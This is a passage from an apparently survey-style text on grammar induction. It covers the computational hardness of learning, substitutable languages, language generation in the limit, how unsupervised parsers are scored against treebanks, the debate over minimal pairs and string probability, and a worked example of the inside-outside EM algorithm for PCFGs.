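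Computing time is a more serious obstacle. Michael Kearns and Valiant proved in 1994 that learning even simple automata, the machines that recognise regular languages, can be as hard as breaking a code. In a public-key code, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. A code-breaker can therefore encrypt many messages and label each result with one bit of the original. If an efficient learner could predict the labels for new encrypted messages, it would be decrypting them without the key. So if the code is secure, no such learner exists. The code's security depends on problems such as factoring certain large numbers being hard, which nobody has proved.

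According to these results, no efficient method can solve every problem in the class, but many individual problems may still be easy. Clark and Lappin compare this to sorting dots on a page into clusters, which is hard in general but easy when the clusters are far apart. Unlike codes, which cryptographers design to resist analysis, languages have to be learnable by the next generation of speakers, so human languages are plausibly among the easier cases. This argument does not explain what makes them easy.

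Inborn knowledge does not automatically remove the difficulty. The hardness proofs use finite sets of grammars, each with a limited number of settings, so a theory with a fixed set of inborn switches can face the same problem. Clark and Lappin complain that nativists have not given a detailed learning model that avoids it.

### Substitutable languages

One approach is to find classes of languages that a learner can learn efficiently. *Polynomial Identification in the Limit of Substitutable Context-free Languages* (Clark and Eyraud, 2007) does this with an idea that the linguist Zellig Harris proposed in the 1950s. The context of a string is the rest of the sentence, so the context of "dog" in "the dog barks" is "the … barks". A language is substitutable if any two strings that share one context share all their contexts. The program that Berwick and colleagues criticise assumes that its language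 is substitutable.

Suppose the learner has heard "the dog barks", "the cat barks" and "the dog sleeps". It lists every string of words inside these sentences, and puts two strings into the same category if they share a context:

| Category | Strings | Shared context |
|---|---|---|
| A | the | |
| B | dog, cat | the … barks |
| C | barks, sleeps | the dog … |
| D | the dog, the cat | … barks |
| E | dog barks, cat barks, dog sleeps | the … |
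| S | the three whole sentences | (nothing on either side) |

It then writes a rule for every way of cutting a string in two. Cutting "the dog barks" after "dog" gives the rule that S can become D followed by C. Cutting "the dog" gives the rule that D can become A followed by B. Applying both rules and then choosing "cat" from B and "sleeps" from C produces "the cat sleeps", which the learner has never heard.

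If the language is substitutable, the learner never produces an ungrammatical sentence, because strings in the same category are interchangeable and each rule replaces part of a grammatical sentence with something that also fits there. The learner also eventually produces every grammatical sentence, provided its input includes one suitable short example for each rule of a grammar for the language. For example, the strings "c" and "acb" are enough to learn the language in which any number of a's comes before a single c and the same number of b's comes after it. Both strings are complete sentences, so they share the empty context and the learner treats them as interchangeable. It can then replace the "c" inside "acb" with "acb" to get "aacbb", and can repeat this step indefinitely.

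The learner uses only positive examples, succeeds even against Gold's adversary, and runs in time polynomial in the total length of the examples. Gold's theorem does not rule this out because some finite languages are not substitutable. Given "a" and "aa", the learner generalizes to any number of a's, so it cannot learn the language containing only those two strings. Clark and Eyraud also tested the learner on a tiny artificial set of English questions, but their proof does not depend on that experiment.

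English, however, is not substitutable, as "eagles eat apples apples" showed. Pronouns cause the same problem. A learner given "I saw her", "I saw Mary" and "Mary left" concludes that "her left" is grammatical. It makes this mistake because it assumes the language is substitutable, so more sentences would not correct it.

Later algorithms require more than one shared context. For example, strings that fit both "I saw …" and "… left" include "Mary" and "the dog", but not "her" or "she". Clark describes a related problem with "rose", which is a noun in "that is a lovely rose" and a verb in "she rose from the table". A learner can define the noun category as everything that fits in all the contexts "rose" and "lily" share, which excludes verbs such as "floated". These methods cover all regular languages and many context-free ones. Ryo Yoshinaka extended them to grammars that treat separated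 words as a unit, such as "which book" and "read" in "Which book did John read?".

The more powerful of these learners have to query whether particular strings are grammatical, as a stand-in for indirect negative evidence. According to Clark, Chihiro Shibata and Yoshinaka showed in 2013 that random sentences can replace these queries for some of the context-free classes, but there is no such proof for a class known to contain English.

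### The right sentences and the right trees

The grammar for the barking dog also gives "the cat sleeps" two trees, one that groups "the cat" and one that groups "cat sleeps". Linguists would accept only the first. Clark and Eyraud's theorem guarantees that the learned grammar produces the right set of sentences, which linguists call weak learning. Strong learning also requires the right trees.

A learner often cannot tell from strings alone which trees are correct. Johnson gives two grammars that both produce every even number of a's. One adds two a's at the same end each time, so "aaaa" has the structure [[aa]aa]. The other adds one a at each end, which gives [a[aa]a]. A learner could hear every string and still not know which grammar the speaker used. *Learning Trees from Strings* notes that different PCFGs can give every string the same probability, so a learner cannot in general recover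 a PCFG from strings, even by using their probabilities.

Strong learning is therefore possible only within a class where the sentences determine the structure. Clark illustrates this with an imaginary language, Schmenglish, which has the same grammatical sentences as English but different trees. If Schmenglish is a possible human language, no child could tell it from English by the sentences alone, though meaning might help.

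In *Consistent Unsupervised Estimators for Anchored PCFGs* (2020), Clark and Nathanaël Fijalkow give conditions under which a learner can recover a PCFG from strings alone. The grammar must satisfy certain limits on ambiguity, and it must be "anchored", meaning that each category has at least one word that no other category produces directly. The learner can then infer a category's contexts from those of its anchor word and use them to calculate the rule probabilities. As the number of sentences grows, its estimates converge on the true grammar, except for the names of the categories. The methods most researchers use to estimate PCFGs from real text have no such guarantee.

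Anchoring is a weaker assumption than substitutability because it allows a word like "rose" to belong to two categories, as long as each category also has a word that belongs only to it. A pronoun such as "they" might anchor noun phrases, but it is harder to think of a single word that could anchor relative clauses. The theorem also assumes that a PCFG produced the sentences, which is at best an approximation for human speech.

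### Producing sentences without knowing the language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan keep Gold's adversary but change the learner's task. After each example, the learner has to produce a sentence instead of guessing the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, every sentence it produces is grammatical and not among the examples so far. They call this generation in the limit, and prove it is possible for any finite or infinite list of infinite languages, such as the list of all infinite context-free languages.

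An example with integers shows why producing new sentences is easier than identifying the language. Suppose each language is a set of evenly spaced integers that either has a smallest member or extends forever in both directions. After seeing 5 and 8, the learner can produce 11, 14, 17 and so on without error, whatever the true language is. But it cannot know whether the language also contains 2, and no learner can identify every language in this class.

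Other classes need a cleverer method. A learner that generates from the first language on the list containing all the examples may produce ungrammatical strings for ever, because if that language contains the whole true language and more, no example will contradict it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a language "critical" if it contains all the examples so far and lies entirely inside every earlier language on the list that also contains them. Each critical language therefore lies inside the one before. The true language eventually becomes critical and stays so, because any earlier language that lacks one of its sentences is ruled out once that sentence appears. At step t, the learner generates from the last critical language among the first t on the list. From some point on, this is always either the true language or a language inside it, so every new sentence is grammatical.

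The learner may end up using a smaller and smaller part of the language. A speaker who could only add another "and rained" to "it rained" would meet the definition. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) summarise work on this problem in another paper titled *Language Generation in the Limit*. Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues showed that a learner cannot, in general, eventually generate every string in the language that it has not yet seen. Kleinberg and Fan Wei found methods that cover at least a fixed share of the language, measured along an ordered list of its strings.

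Generation is too low a standard for children. Pinker's Learnability Condition also requires the learner to reject the sentences that speakers reject, and a learner that generates successfully may be unable to reject them. The theorem shows that a learner can produce an endless supply of new grammatical sentences without having identified the language, which limits what can be inferred from a language model's fluent output.

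Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit*, proved exactly when generation is possible, and checked the proof by computer. Each language must be assigned a finite set of "witness" sentences so that, for any finite set of examples, the languages that contain all the examples and have all their witnesses among them share infinitely many sentences. The learner can then produce these shared sentences without deciding which of the languages is correct, whereas Angluin's telltale sentences have to rule out smaller languages.

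None of this limits how many examples the learner needs. For a finite list of languages, Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that some fixed number is enough for generation. Identification has no such number even with two languages, for example all strings and all strings of even length, because the first odd-length string may come arbitrarily late. Although a sufficient number exists for generation, Arenas and colleagues prove that no program can calculate one for every pair of infinite context-free languages. For any computer program, they construct two grammars that share exactly 2ᵗ sentences if the program stops after t steps. A learner that has seen only those shared sentences has no safe choice left, so it needs more than 2ᵗ examples. A method for calculating a sufficient number would therefore also determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no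 general method can do. For regular languages the number is calculable, but in the worst case it grows doubly exponentially with the number of languages on the list.

A learner may also fail because its memory is limited. *GenLimitLib* (2026), a library of computer-checked proofs about generation, includes an example by Kleinberg and colleagues with only three languages. A learner cannot succeed on them if it proposes a language to generate from at each step and remembers only its previous proposal.

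## How an induced grammar is scored

A learner in a proof either succeeds or fails, but a program run on real sentences usually gets only some of their structure right. Researchers most often measure how much by comparing its trees with those in a treebank.

### Precision, recall and F1

In "the dog chased a cat", a treebank marks three constituents: [the dog], [chased a cat] and [a cat]. The whole sentence and the single words are constituents too, but no program can get them wrong, so Klein and Manning leave them out. Precision is the share of the program's constituents that are also in the treebank. Recall is the share of the treebank's constituents that the program finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, usually multiplied by 100:

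F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean is low if either precision or recall is low, so a program gains little by proposing only the few constituents most likely to be correct. Unlabelled F1 ignores category names, so a program gets credit for [a cat] whether it labels those words a noun phrase or category 17.

Two trees that require no learning at all score as follows:

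| Tree | Its constituents | Matches | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-branching: [the [dog [chased [a cat]]]] | [dog chased a cat], [chased a cat], [a cat] | 2 of 3 | 67 |
| Left-branching: [[[[the dog] chased] a] cat] | [the dog], [the dog chased], [the dog chased a] | 1 of 3 | 33 |

Small decisions about what to count can change these numbers a lot. If the whole sentence counted, the two scores would be 75 and 50. Klein and Manning's program scored 51.2 on ATIS, a collection of enquiries about flights, when one-word noun phrases counted, and 63.3 when they did not. Menno van Zaanen's *Bootstrapping Structure using Similarity* gives a precision of 86% on ATIS, but it uses a more lenient measure. That measure accepts any constituent that does not partly overlap one in the treebank. Klein and Manning list van Zaanen's system with an F1 of 39.2.

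### Baselines and ceilings

Klein and Manning's main test set, WSJ-10, contains the 7,422 sentences of up to ten words in the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank, a large annotated corpus of English. Their program scored 71 on it, which is 41 points above random trees but only 11 points above purely right-branching trees. English phrases tend to branch to the right because verbs come before their objects and prepositions before their nouns, so a program that scores 60, the same as right-branching trees, may have found only this tendency.

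Klein and Manning add that a program can score below the right-branching baseline and still have had some success, since it has to discover the tendency to branch right for itself. It therefore helps to look at which constituents a program finds. Right-branching trees always miss a subject such as [the dog], so a program that finds subjects has learned something the baseline doesn't capture.

The highest possible score is often below 100, because many programs produce only binary trees, in which every constituent splits into exactly two parts, while the treebank leaves many noun phrases flat. In "the big dog barked", the treebank marks [the big dog] and nothing inside it. A binary tree has to add either [the big] or [big dog], which counts as a mistake. Even a tree that correctly includes [the big dog], along with [big dog], has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 67. On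 WSJ-10, the best possible binary trees score 87.

The type of grammar can lower the highest possible score. *Natural language grammar induction with a generative constituent-context model* (Klein and Manning, 2005) describes a simple PCFG whose categories are just the part-of-speech tags of each phrase's main word. Even when trained on the correct trees, it scored only 53.5, less than right-branching trees, because it cannot encode whether a verb should combine first with its subject or with its object. The unsupervised version's score of 48.2 therefore reflects the weakness of this grammar more than the difficulty of learning it.

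### Short and long sentences

A three-word sentence has only two binary trees, so a random guess is right half the time. The number of trees grows exponentially with length, so a random guess is much less likely to be right for a long sentence. *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing* (Dyer, Melis and Blunsom, 2019) estimates that random trees score 33.7 on WSJ-10, which contains only short sentences, but 18.3 on the treebank's standard test set, which includes sentences of every length. The neural program ON-LSTM scored 65.1 on the short sentences and 47.7 on the full set. A program that scored 71 on short sentences in 2002 may therefore be no better than one that scored 50 on the full set in 2020.

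### How annotation gets into unsupervised results

A program can benefit from annotation without training on parse trees. Klein and Manning's program scored 71 with the treebank's part-of-speech tags but 63.2 with automatically induced word classes, only about three points above the right-branching baseline. Clark and Lappin describe the set-up with treebank tags as semi-supervised, although they think a better automatic tagger might recover most of the loss.

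Removing punctuation also affects the score. If the full stop in "the dog chased a cat." stays in as a sixth item, every constituent of a right-branching tree ends in the full stop, as in [a cat .]. None of them matches the treebank, so the score drops from 67 to 0. The preference for right-branching trees is therefore far more successful without punctuation. Removing it takes very little annotation, since a short list of characters would do, and children do not hear commas. But punctuation also marks some phrase boundaries, so a program without it loses that information.

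The settings of a program are a less visible route. Someone has to decide how many categories it may use, for example, or when to stop training. If researchers try several options and keep the one with the highest F1 on annotated sentences, the treebank has helped to choose the result. Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020), in *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, measured how much this matters for four neural programs. They also trained a supervised parser, a program that learns from correct trees, on the same annotated sentences. The table gives F1 on full-length sentences by the number of annotated sentences available:

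| Annotated sentences | ON-LSTM | PRPN | DIORA | Compound PCFG | Supervised parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 42.4 | 46.6 | 39.2 | – |
| 15 | 51.5 | 44.6 | 47.7 | 39.2 | 42.1 |
| 55 | 51.1 | 44.7 | 47.6 | 39.2 | 55.5 |
| 1,700 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 48.0 | 39.2 | 81.2 |

Tuning on 15 sentences raised ON-LSTM's score by 12.5 points and moved it from last place to first. The other three programs gained little or nothing. The tuned programs had still learned something from raw text, since three of them beat a supervised parser trained on the same 15 sentences. But a supervised parser trained on 55 sentences beat all four, and one trained on the 1,700 sentences that researchers commonly used for tuning scored 81.2.

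Shi and colleagues recommend either tuning without any annotation, or using as little annotation as possible and comparing the result with a supervised parser trained on the same sentences. Only scores from models tuned without annotation are relevant to claims about children. The treebank still has some influence on these scores, because researchers tend to develop designs that have done well on it before.

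Shi and colleagues also found that vocabulary size affected every program they tested. The Compound PCFG had scored much better in earlier work, which kept the 10,000 most frequent words and replaced all others with a single symbol. About 80% of the replaced words were nouns or adjectives, so the symbol may have served as a ready-made word class.

### Parsers that favour English

ON-LSTM and PRPN are language models, and a separate procedure turns their internal numbers into trees. Dyer and colleagues showed that this procedure favours right-branching trees whatever the model has learned. The procedure gives each word a score, which for ON-LSTM reflects how much earlier information the network discards at that word. It then splits the sentence just before the highest-scoring word and splits each part the same way. That word still has the highest score in the right-hand part, so the next split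 there separates it from everything after it.

As a result, the procedure cannot produce the correct tree for "some trees grow branches leftwards", which is [[some trees] [[grow branches] leftwards]]. If it splits before "grow", it must then separate "grow" from "branches leftwards". It can produce 13 of the 14 binary trees for a five-word sentence, but the share of possible trees it can produce approaches zero as sentences get longer.

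With random scores for the words, the procedure, which favours right-branching trees, reaches 37.5 on WSJ-10. Unbiased random trees reach 33.7, and a mirror-image version that favours left-branching trees reaches 31.6. Dyer and colleagues then applied both versions to the same ordinary neural language model, which had no special design for syntax. On full-length sentences, the right-branching version scored 47.0, almost as much as ON-LSTM, and the left-branching version scored 33.8. The bias alone does not explain the whole gap, because the two versions differ by only about three points on these sentences when the word scores are random. The model's numbers may also suit one version better than the other.

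Dyer and colleagues accept such a bias in a program meant only to parse English. The bias would be reasonable in a model of children only with an account of how a child learns which way the language branches. Other programs have their own biases. *Structural Optimization Ambiguity and Simplicity Bias in Unsupervised Neural Grammar Induction* (2024) found that parsers of different designs agreed with each other less than did parsers of the same design trained from different random starting points. Tests on left-branching languages can reveal whether a program's success depends on a bias that suits English.

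### Is a treebank the right target?

The Penn Treebank follows its annotators' conventions, and Klein and Manning call it "sometimes arbitrary or even inconsistent". Their program often grouped the possessive "'s" with the noun after it, while the treebank groups it with the noun before it. Linguists have argued for both analyses. The program also proposed constituents like [big dog] inside [the big dog], which Clark and Lappin consider well motivated even though they count as errors. Other mistakes are harder to defend, such as attaching a preposition to the verb before it instead of to the phrase after it.

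Annotators also disagree about word classes. Clark and Lappin compared eight hand-made sets of part-of-speech tags for the same text. In the worst case, knowing a word's tag in one set still left more than a third of the uncertainty about its tag in another. This is partly because some sets make finer distinctions than others, but a program that reproduced one set perfectly would still lose points when scored against another.

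A score well below 100 may therefore reflect either a failure to learn or a reasonable alternative analysis. Even a high F1 does not show that a program has learned which strings are ungrammatical, because it can assign good trees to grammatical sentences and still assign trees to ungrammatical strings with equal confidence.

### Labels and prediction

Labelled scores, which some work on child-directed speech uses, also require the right categories. This is a stricter test, because a grammar needs to treat [the dog] and [a cat] as the same kind of phrase to generalize. But induced categories have no names, so researchers must first match them with the treebank's, for example by pairing each one with the category it coincides with most often. This uses the annotation again and favours programs with many categories. A program that gave every constituent its own category would match perfectly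 without having learned any categories.

Clark and Lappin also discuss measuring how well a grammar predicts text it was not trained on, which requires no annotation. Researchers usually report this as perplexity. A perplexity of 50 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. But a grammar that predicts text better does not necessarily produce better trees. Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues (2026), in *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing*, note that as training progresses, the probability a PCFG gives to its sentences becomes only weakly correlated with F1. A model can also improve its predictions by learning which words go with which topics.

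### Minimal pairs and their critics

Minimal pairs test more directly whether a model distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and they work for any model that assigns probabilities to sentences. The model's score is the share of pairs in which it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing gives 50%. BLiMP, a widely used collection, has 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs each, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) describes BLiMP's human baseline, in which twenty people judged 335 pairs each. Individually they chose the intended sentence roughly 90% of the time, and their combined judgments were right for 96% of pairs.

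Researchers dispute whether these probabilities measure grammatical knowledge. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three language models and 80 people whether individual sentences were grammatical. The models tended to answer yes to everything, and their answers often changed when the question was repeated. Jennifer Hu and colleagues replied that the models did almost perfectly on the same material if one compared the probabilities of paired sentences instead of asking for a judgment.

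Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, called this a double standard, because people can judge a sentence without seeing it paired with another. They argued that if probability reflected grammaticality, most grammatical sentences should score above some cut-off and most ungrammatical ones below it. They looked for the best cut-off for each of 13 models on two collections of sentences, including BLiMP, but these cut-offs classified only 55% to 61% of the sentences correctly.

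Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answer that no such cut-off should be expected, even for a model that knows the grammar. A sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its message, as well as on whether it contains a mistake. If P(m) is the probability of the message and ε the small probability of a mistake, then approximately:

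- log P(grammatical sentence) = log P(m)
- log P(ungrammatical partner) = log P(m) + log ε + a constant

If both sentences convey the same message, subtracting one line from the other removes P(m) and leaves only the effect of the mistake. If the sentences are unrelated, the difference in P(m) can outweigh that effect. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom talk about several moons.

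Hu and colleagues tested this account on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. As it predicts, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rose and fell together, and larger differences in probability went with larger differences in people's ratings. In English, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs. But when the researchers pooled the sentences, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. The account also predicts that the match with human ratings weakens when the paired sentences differ more in meaning. This held in English, but the Chinese data showed no clear sign of it.

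This is a good answer to the argument about cut-offs, and it fits the point that no probability threshold can separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings in an infinite language. But it does not address the complaint that people can do something the models were not shown to do. Hu and colleagues reply that judging a sentence also requires knowing what "grammatical" means, and that a model could lack this knowledge but know as much about structure as a model that could answer. Günther and other critics still called for more rigorous comparisons in a 2026 conference talk, *Of Apples and Oranges*.

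Even a well-matched pair does not show how the model made its choice. A model can choose "the payrolls have fallen" over "the payrolls has fallen" just by matching the verb to the nearest noun. Only pairs with a misleading noun between the subject and the verb, like the earlier one about the payrolls of the factory, can expose that shortcut.

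## Learning a grammar by making the corpus probable

Most programs that learn an explicit grammar from unannotated sentences use maximum likelihood. A researcher decides which categories and rules the grammar may use, and the program looks for the rule probabilities that make the corpus as probable as possible. *Notes on the Inside-Outside Algorithm* presents this as a way to tune a grammar to its data.

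Without a treebank in which to count the rules, the program has to consider every tree that each sentence might have. The quantity to maximize is therefore:

log P(corpus) = Σ (over sentences) log Σ (over the sentence's trees) P(tree)

The inner sum, which gives a sentence's probability, looks hopeless, because a long sentence can have billions of trees.

### Summing over trees without listing them

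The inside algorithm, which James Baker published in 1979, makes the sum manageable because different trees share parts. For each category A and each stretch of words from position i to position j, it calculates I(A, i, j), the probability that A produces exactly those words:

- **One word:** I(A, i, i) = P(A → wᵢ)
- **Several words:** I(A, i, j) = Σ P(A → B C) × I(B, i, k) × I(C, k+1, j), summed over all pairs of categories B and C and all split points k from i to j − 1

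The program starts with single words, works up to longer stretches, and stores each result for reuse. The value for S over the whole sentence is the sentence's probability. A 20-word sentence has only 210 stretches and 1,330 ways in total to split a stretch in two. The number of splits grows only with the cube of the sentence's length.

### Expectation-maximization on two sentences

The program could estimate the rule probabilities if it knew the trees, and it could judge the trees if it knew the rule probabilities. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts from a guess at the probabilities and alternates between two steps:

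1. **Expectation.** Work out each tree's share of its sentence's total probability, and count the rules in proportion. A rule in a tree with a share of 2/3 counts as two thirds of a use.
2. **Maximization.** Divide each rule's count by the total for its category, just as one would with a treebank.

Each round either raises the probability of the corpus or leaves it unchanged. Researchers call the version for PCFGs the inside-outside algorithm, because counting the rules without listing the trees requires probabilities for what is inside each stretch of a sentence and for everything outside it.

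Take a corpus of two sentences, "the dog barks" and "see the dog", written as the tags D N V and V D N (D stands for determiner). The grammar has one phrase category, P, which can become D N, N V or V D. S can become P V, V P, D P or P N. Each sentence then has two trees:

| Sentence | Tree with [D N] | Other tree |
|---|---|---|
| D N V | [[D N] V] | [D [N V]] |
| V D N | [V [D N]] | [[V D] N] |

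At first, each rule for S has probability 1/4 and each rule for P has probability 1/3. Every tree uses one rule of each kind, so its probability is 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, and the two trees for each sentence get a weight of 1/2 each. The rule "P becomes D N" gets 1/2 from each sentence, or 1 in total. The rules "P becomes N V" and "P becomes V D" get 1/2 each, because each appears in a tree for only one sentence. Dividing by the total of 2 gives new probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The four rules for S get 1/2 each, so their probabilities stay at 1/4.

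In the second round, a tree with [D N] has probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and the other tree has 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The first tree's share is therefore (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/16) = 2/3. The rules for S that go with [D N] now collect 2/3 each and the others 1/3, so their probabilities change too:

| Round | P → D N | P → N V, P → V D (each) | S → P V, S → V P (each) | S → D P, S → P N (each) | Tree with [D N] | Other tree | Share of [D N] |
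|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2/9 | 1/36 | 8/9 |
| 4 | 8/9 | 1/18 | 4/9 | 1/18 | 32/81 | 1/324 | 128/129 |

The program analysed "the dog" as a phrase without being told to, because one rule for "the dog" helps to produce both sentences, while each alternative helps with only one. The probability of the corpus rises from 1/36 towards 1/4, the most any grammar can give it.

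### Getting stuck

The result depends on the starting point. Suppose "P becomes D N" starts at 1/7 and the other two rules for P at 3/7 each. The share of the trees with [D N] is then 1/4 in the first round, 2/11 in the second and 8/89 in the third, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. The rule for [D N] still gains from occurring in both sentences, but not enough to make up for its low starting probability. The program ends with a grammar that gives the corpus a probability of only 1/16 and also produces the strings "D V D" and "N V N". This grammar is a local optimum, meaning that any small change to it makes the corpus less probable, so EM cannot leave it.

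The 300 wrong grammars that Carroll and Charniak's program reached from 300 random starting points were also local optima. An earlier run had ended with a grammar that needed 1.245 bits per word to encode its training sentences of up to eight words. The correct grammar needed 1.220, and fewer bits mean a higher probability, so the program had missed a grammar that was better by its own standard. It found the correct grammar once it was given six prohibitions, including one against verbs inside pronoun phrases. Carroll and Charniak give the example of a child who knows that an object's colour depends on the object, not the other way round, and who might similarly expect adjectives to depend on nouns.

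Reuse helped in the example with the dog, but it can also mislead. For *Lexical Heads, Phrase Structure and the Induction of Grammar*, de Marcken (1995) generated 1,000 three-word sentences in which the first word strongly predicted the second, the second weakly predicted the third, and the first did not predict the third at all. In 12 of 20 runs, EM settled on a grammar that linked the third word to the first, although better grammars were available. The program started with no information about which words go together, so the rules that occurred in the most trees gained probability first, and the inferior grammar used two of them. To reach a better grammar, the program would have had to change the preferred rules of three categories at the same time.

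### Probable sentences with the wrong trees

A better search would not be enough, because a grammar can fit the corpus perfectly and still assign the wrong trees. Carroll and Charniak ran their program on five strings: "verb", "noun verb", "verb noun", "det noun verb" and "verb det noun". They expected a grammar that groups the determiner with the noun, but the program found one with a separate rule for each string, in which the determiner and the noun attach directly to the verb. Both grammars give every string a probability of 1/5, so the corpus gives no reason to prefer either.

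Carroll and Charniak call the second kind a "memorizing grammar", and point out that no PCFG can make a corpus more probable than its memorizing grammar does. In their larger experiments they drew the rules from one set of sentences and estimated the probabilities on another, so that memorizing sentences would give a grammar no advantage. They also liked the idea of a prior that favours simpler grammars, but saw no way to include one in their calculations.

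Sometimes the wrong trees even fit the corpus better. Linguists group "walking on ice" as [walking [on ice]], partly because "on ice" can move as a unit, as in "it is on ice that I walked". But in a simple probabilistic grammar, grouping two words makes the text more probable if one helps to predict the other. De Marcken expects that a verb gives more information about the preposition after it than the preposition gives about its noun, so grouping [walking on] would make English text more probable. De Marcken proposes letting each phrase carry its main word, so that "walking" can help to predict "on" without forming a phrase with it.

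Experiments on treebank text support the same conclusion. Pereira and Schabes (1992), in *Inside-Outside Reestimation from Partially Bracketed Corpora*, gave the inside-outside algorithm hand-made brackets along with the part-of-speech tags, and its bracketing accuracy on new sentences rose above 90%. De Marcken notes that, in their experiments, one grammar could fit the text at least as well as another but bracket it much less accurately. In 2007 Mark Johnson and colleagues took a grammar trained on a treebank and continued training it on bare sentences. The sentences became more probable, but the grammar moved well away from the original. Because training started from a good grammar, getting stuck in a poor local optimum cannot explain this result.

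In *Depth-bounding is effective*, Jin, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2018) found a correlation of 0.39 between the probability of the corpus and the accuracy of the trees, across 60 runs of a Bayesian program on English sentences of up to 20 words. Most runs were still more accurate than right-branching trees, including many with no limit on how deeply phrases could nest. Inducing a PCFG from words was therefore possible by 2018, but the probability of the corpus was a poor guide to which runs had produced accurate trees.

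### Neural rule probabilities

Kim, Dyer and Rush (2019), in *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction*, found that maximum likelihood works much better if the program computes the rule probabilities with a neural network. In a traditional PCFG, each rule's probability is a separate number. In their neural PCFG, each category has a vector, here a list of 256 numbers, and the probabilities come from the vectors:

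P(A → B C) = exp(u_BC · w_A) / Σ exp(u_B′C′ · w_A)

Here w_A is the vector of the parent category, u_BC is the vector of a pair of children, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The sum runs over all pairs of children, so the probabilities of A's rules add up to 1. Categories with similar vectors get similar rule probabilities, and what the program learns about one category affects the others.

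The result is still an ordinary PCFG with the same limitations, and only the search for good probabilities has changed. The program computes the corpus's probability with the inside algorithm and repeatedly adjusts the vectors to raise it, using the same expected rule counts as EM. In preliminary experiments, Kim and colleagues could not learn a meaningful grammar when each rule had its own separate number. They mention evidence that models with more parameters than necessary are often easier to optimize, which may explain the difference.

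Their program learned from words without part-of-speech tags or punctuation. It had 30 categories for phrases and 60 for single words. On full-length English test sentences it scored 50.8, against 39.5 for right-branching trees. A "compound" version, which draws a random vector for each sentence to shift all the rule probabilities together, scored 55.2. The shift can make a film a more likely object when the verb is "watched", for example. Shi and colleagues got a much lower score for the compound version, which shows that such results depend on the vocabulary.

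### Thousands of symbols, some of them duplicates

A PCFG's rules ignore the surrounding words, but extra categories can partly compensate, for example by separating singular noun phrases from plural ones. The obstacle is the number of rules. With 30 phrase categories and 60 word categories, there are already 30 × 90 × 90 = 243,000 possible rules for splitting a phrase in two.

SN-PCFG, a program from 2023, avoids the problem by assuming that a phrase chooses its left and right parts independently:

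P(A → B C) = P(B on the left | A) × P(C on the right | A)

With 4,096 phrase categories and 8,192 word categories, assuming that a category's left and right parts are chosen independently reduces the table of probabilities from about 618 billion entries to about 100 million. However, a category then cannot require a particular left part to go with a particular right part. Yamaki and colleagues tested the effect of this assumption in their own model. With 30 phrase categories, dropping the assumption raised the score from 42.1 to 44.7, while keeping it and moving to 4,096 categories raised the score to 64.6.

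Many of the extra symbols may be redundant. Park and Kim (2025), in *Probability Distribution Collapse*, found that categories in a neural PCFG often end up with nearly the same rules. They measured the difference between two categories on a scale from 0, for identical rule probabilities, to about 0.69, for no overlap. Two categories with a difference of 0.2 shared 71% of their most important rules.

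One cause is that all parent categories use the same vectors for pairs of child categories. If the vector for B C grows longer to fit one parent, the rule probabilities of every other parent also change. Park and Kim therefore gave all these vectors the same length and made several other changes to the network.

Their evidence that collapse is the main bottleneck is mixed. Averaged over all pairs of categories, the new design made the rules that produce words more distinct (0.63 instead of 0.56), but not the rules that build phrases (0.65 instead of 0.66). On its own, the new design scored 46.2 on English, less than the 52.3 they list for the original neural PCFG. It scored higher than the original only when both were trained with parse-focusing, in which trees from three other unsupervised parsers guide the training. With 30 phrase categories, the original then scored 68.3 and the new design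 69.4. With 90 categories, the new design reached 70.2.

Most of the improvement therefore came from the other parsers' trees. Those parsers had learned from the same text without annotation, so 70.2 is still a result from raw text in a broad sense. But it depends on several programs combined, and researchers already knew how well the three parsers score against the treebank. When Park and Kim used the treebank's own trees for guidance, the 30-category grammar reached only 73.7, so its unsupervised score of 69.4 was close to the most it could achieve.

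### Hol-PCFG

Yamaki and colleagues' own program, Hol-PCFG, dates from July 2026 and learns from text alone in its basic version. It keeps SN-PCFG's independence assumption but replaces the neural networks that score the rules with a fixed operation called circular correlation. For two vectors a and b with positions numbered from 0, entry k of the result is:

(a ⋆ b)ₖ = Σᵢ aᵢ × bₖ₊ᵢ, where positions past the end wrap round to the beginning

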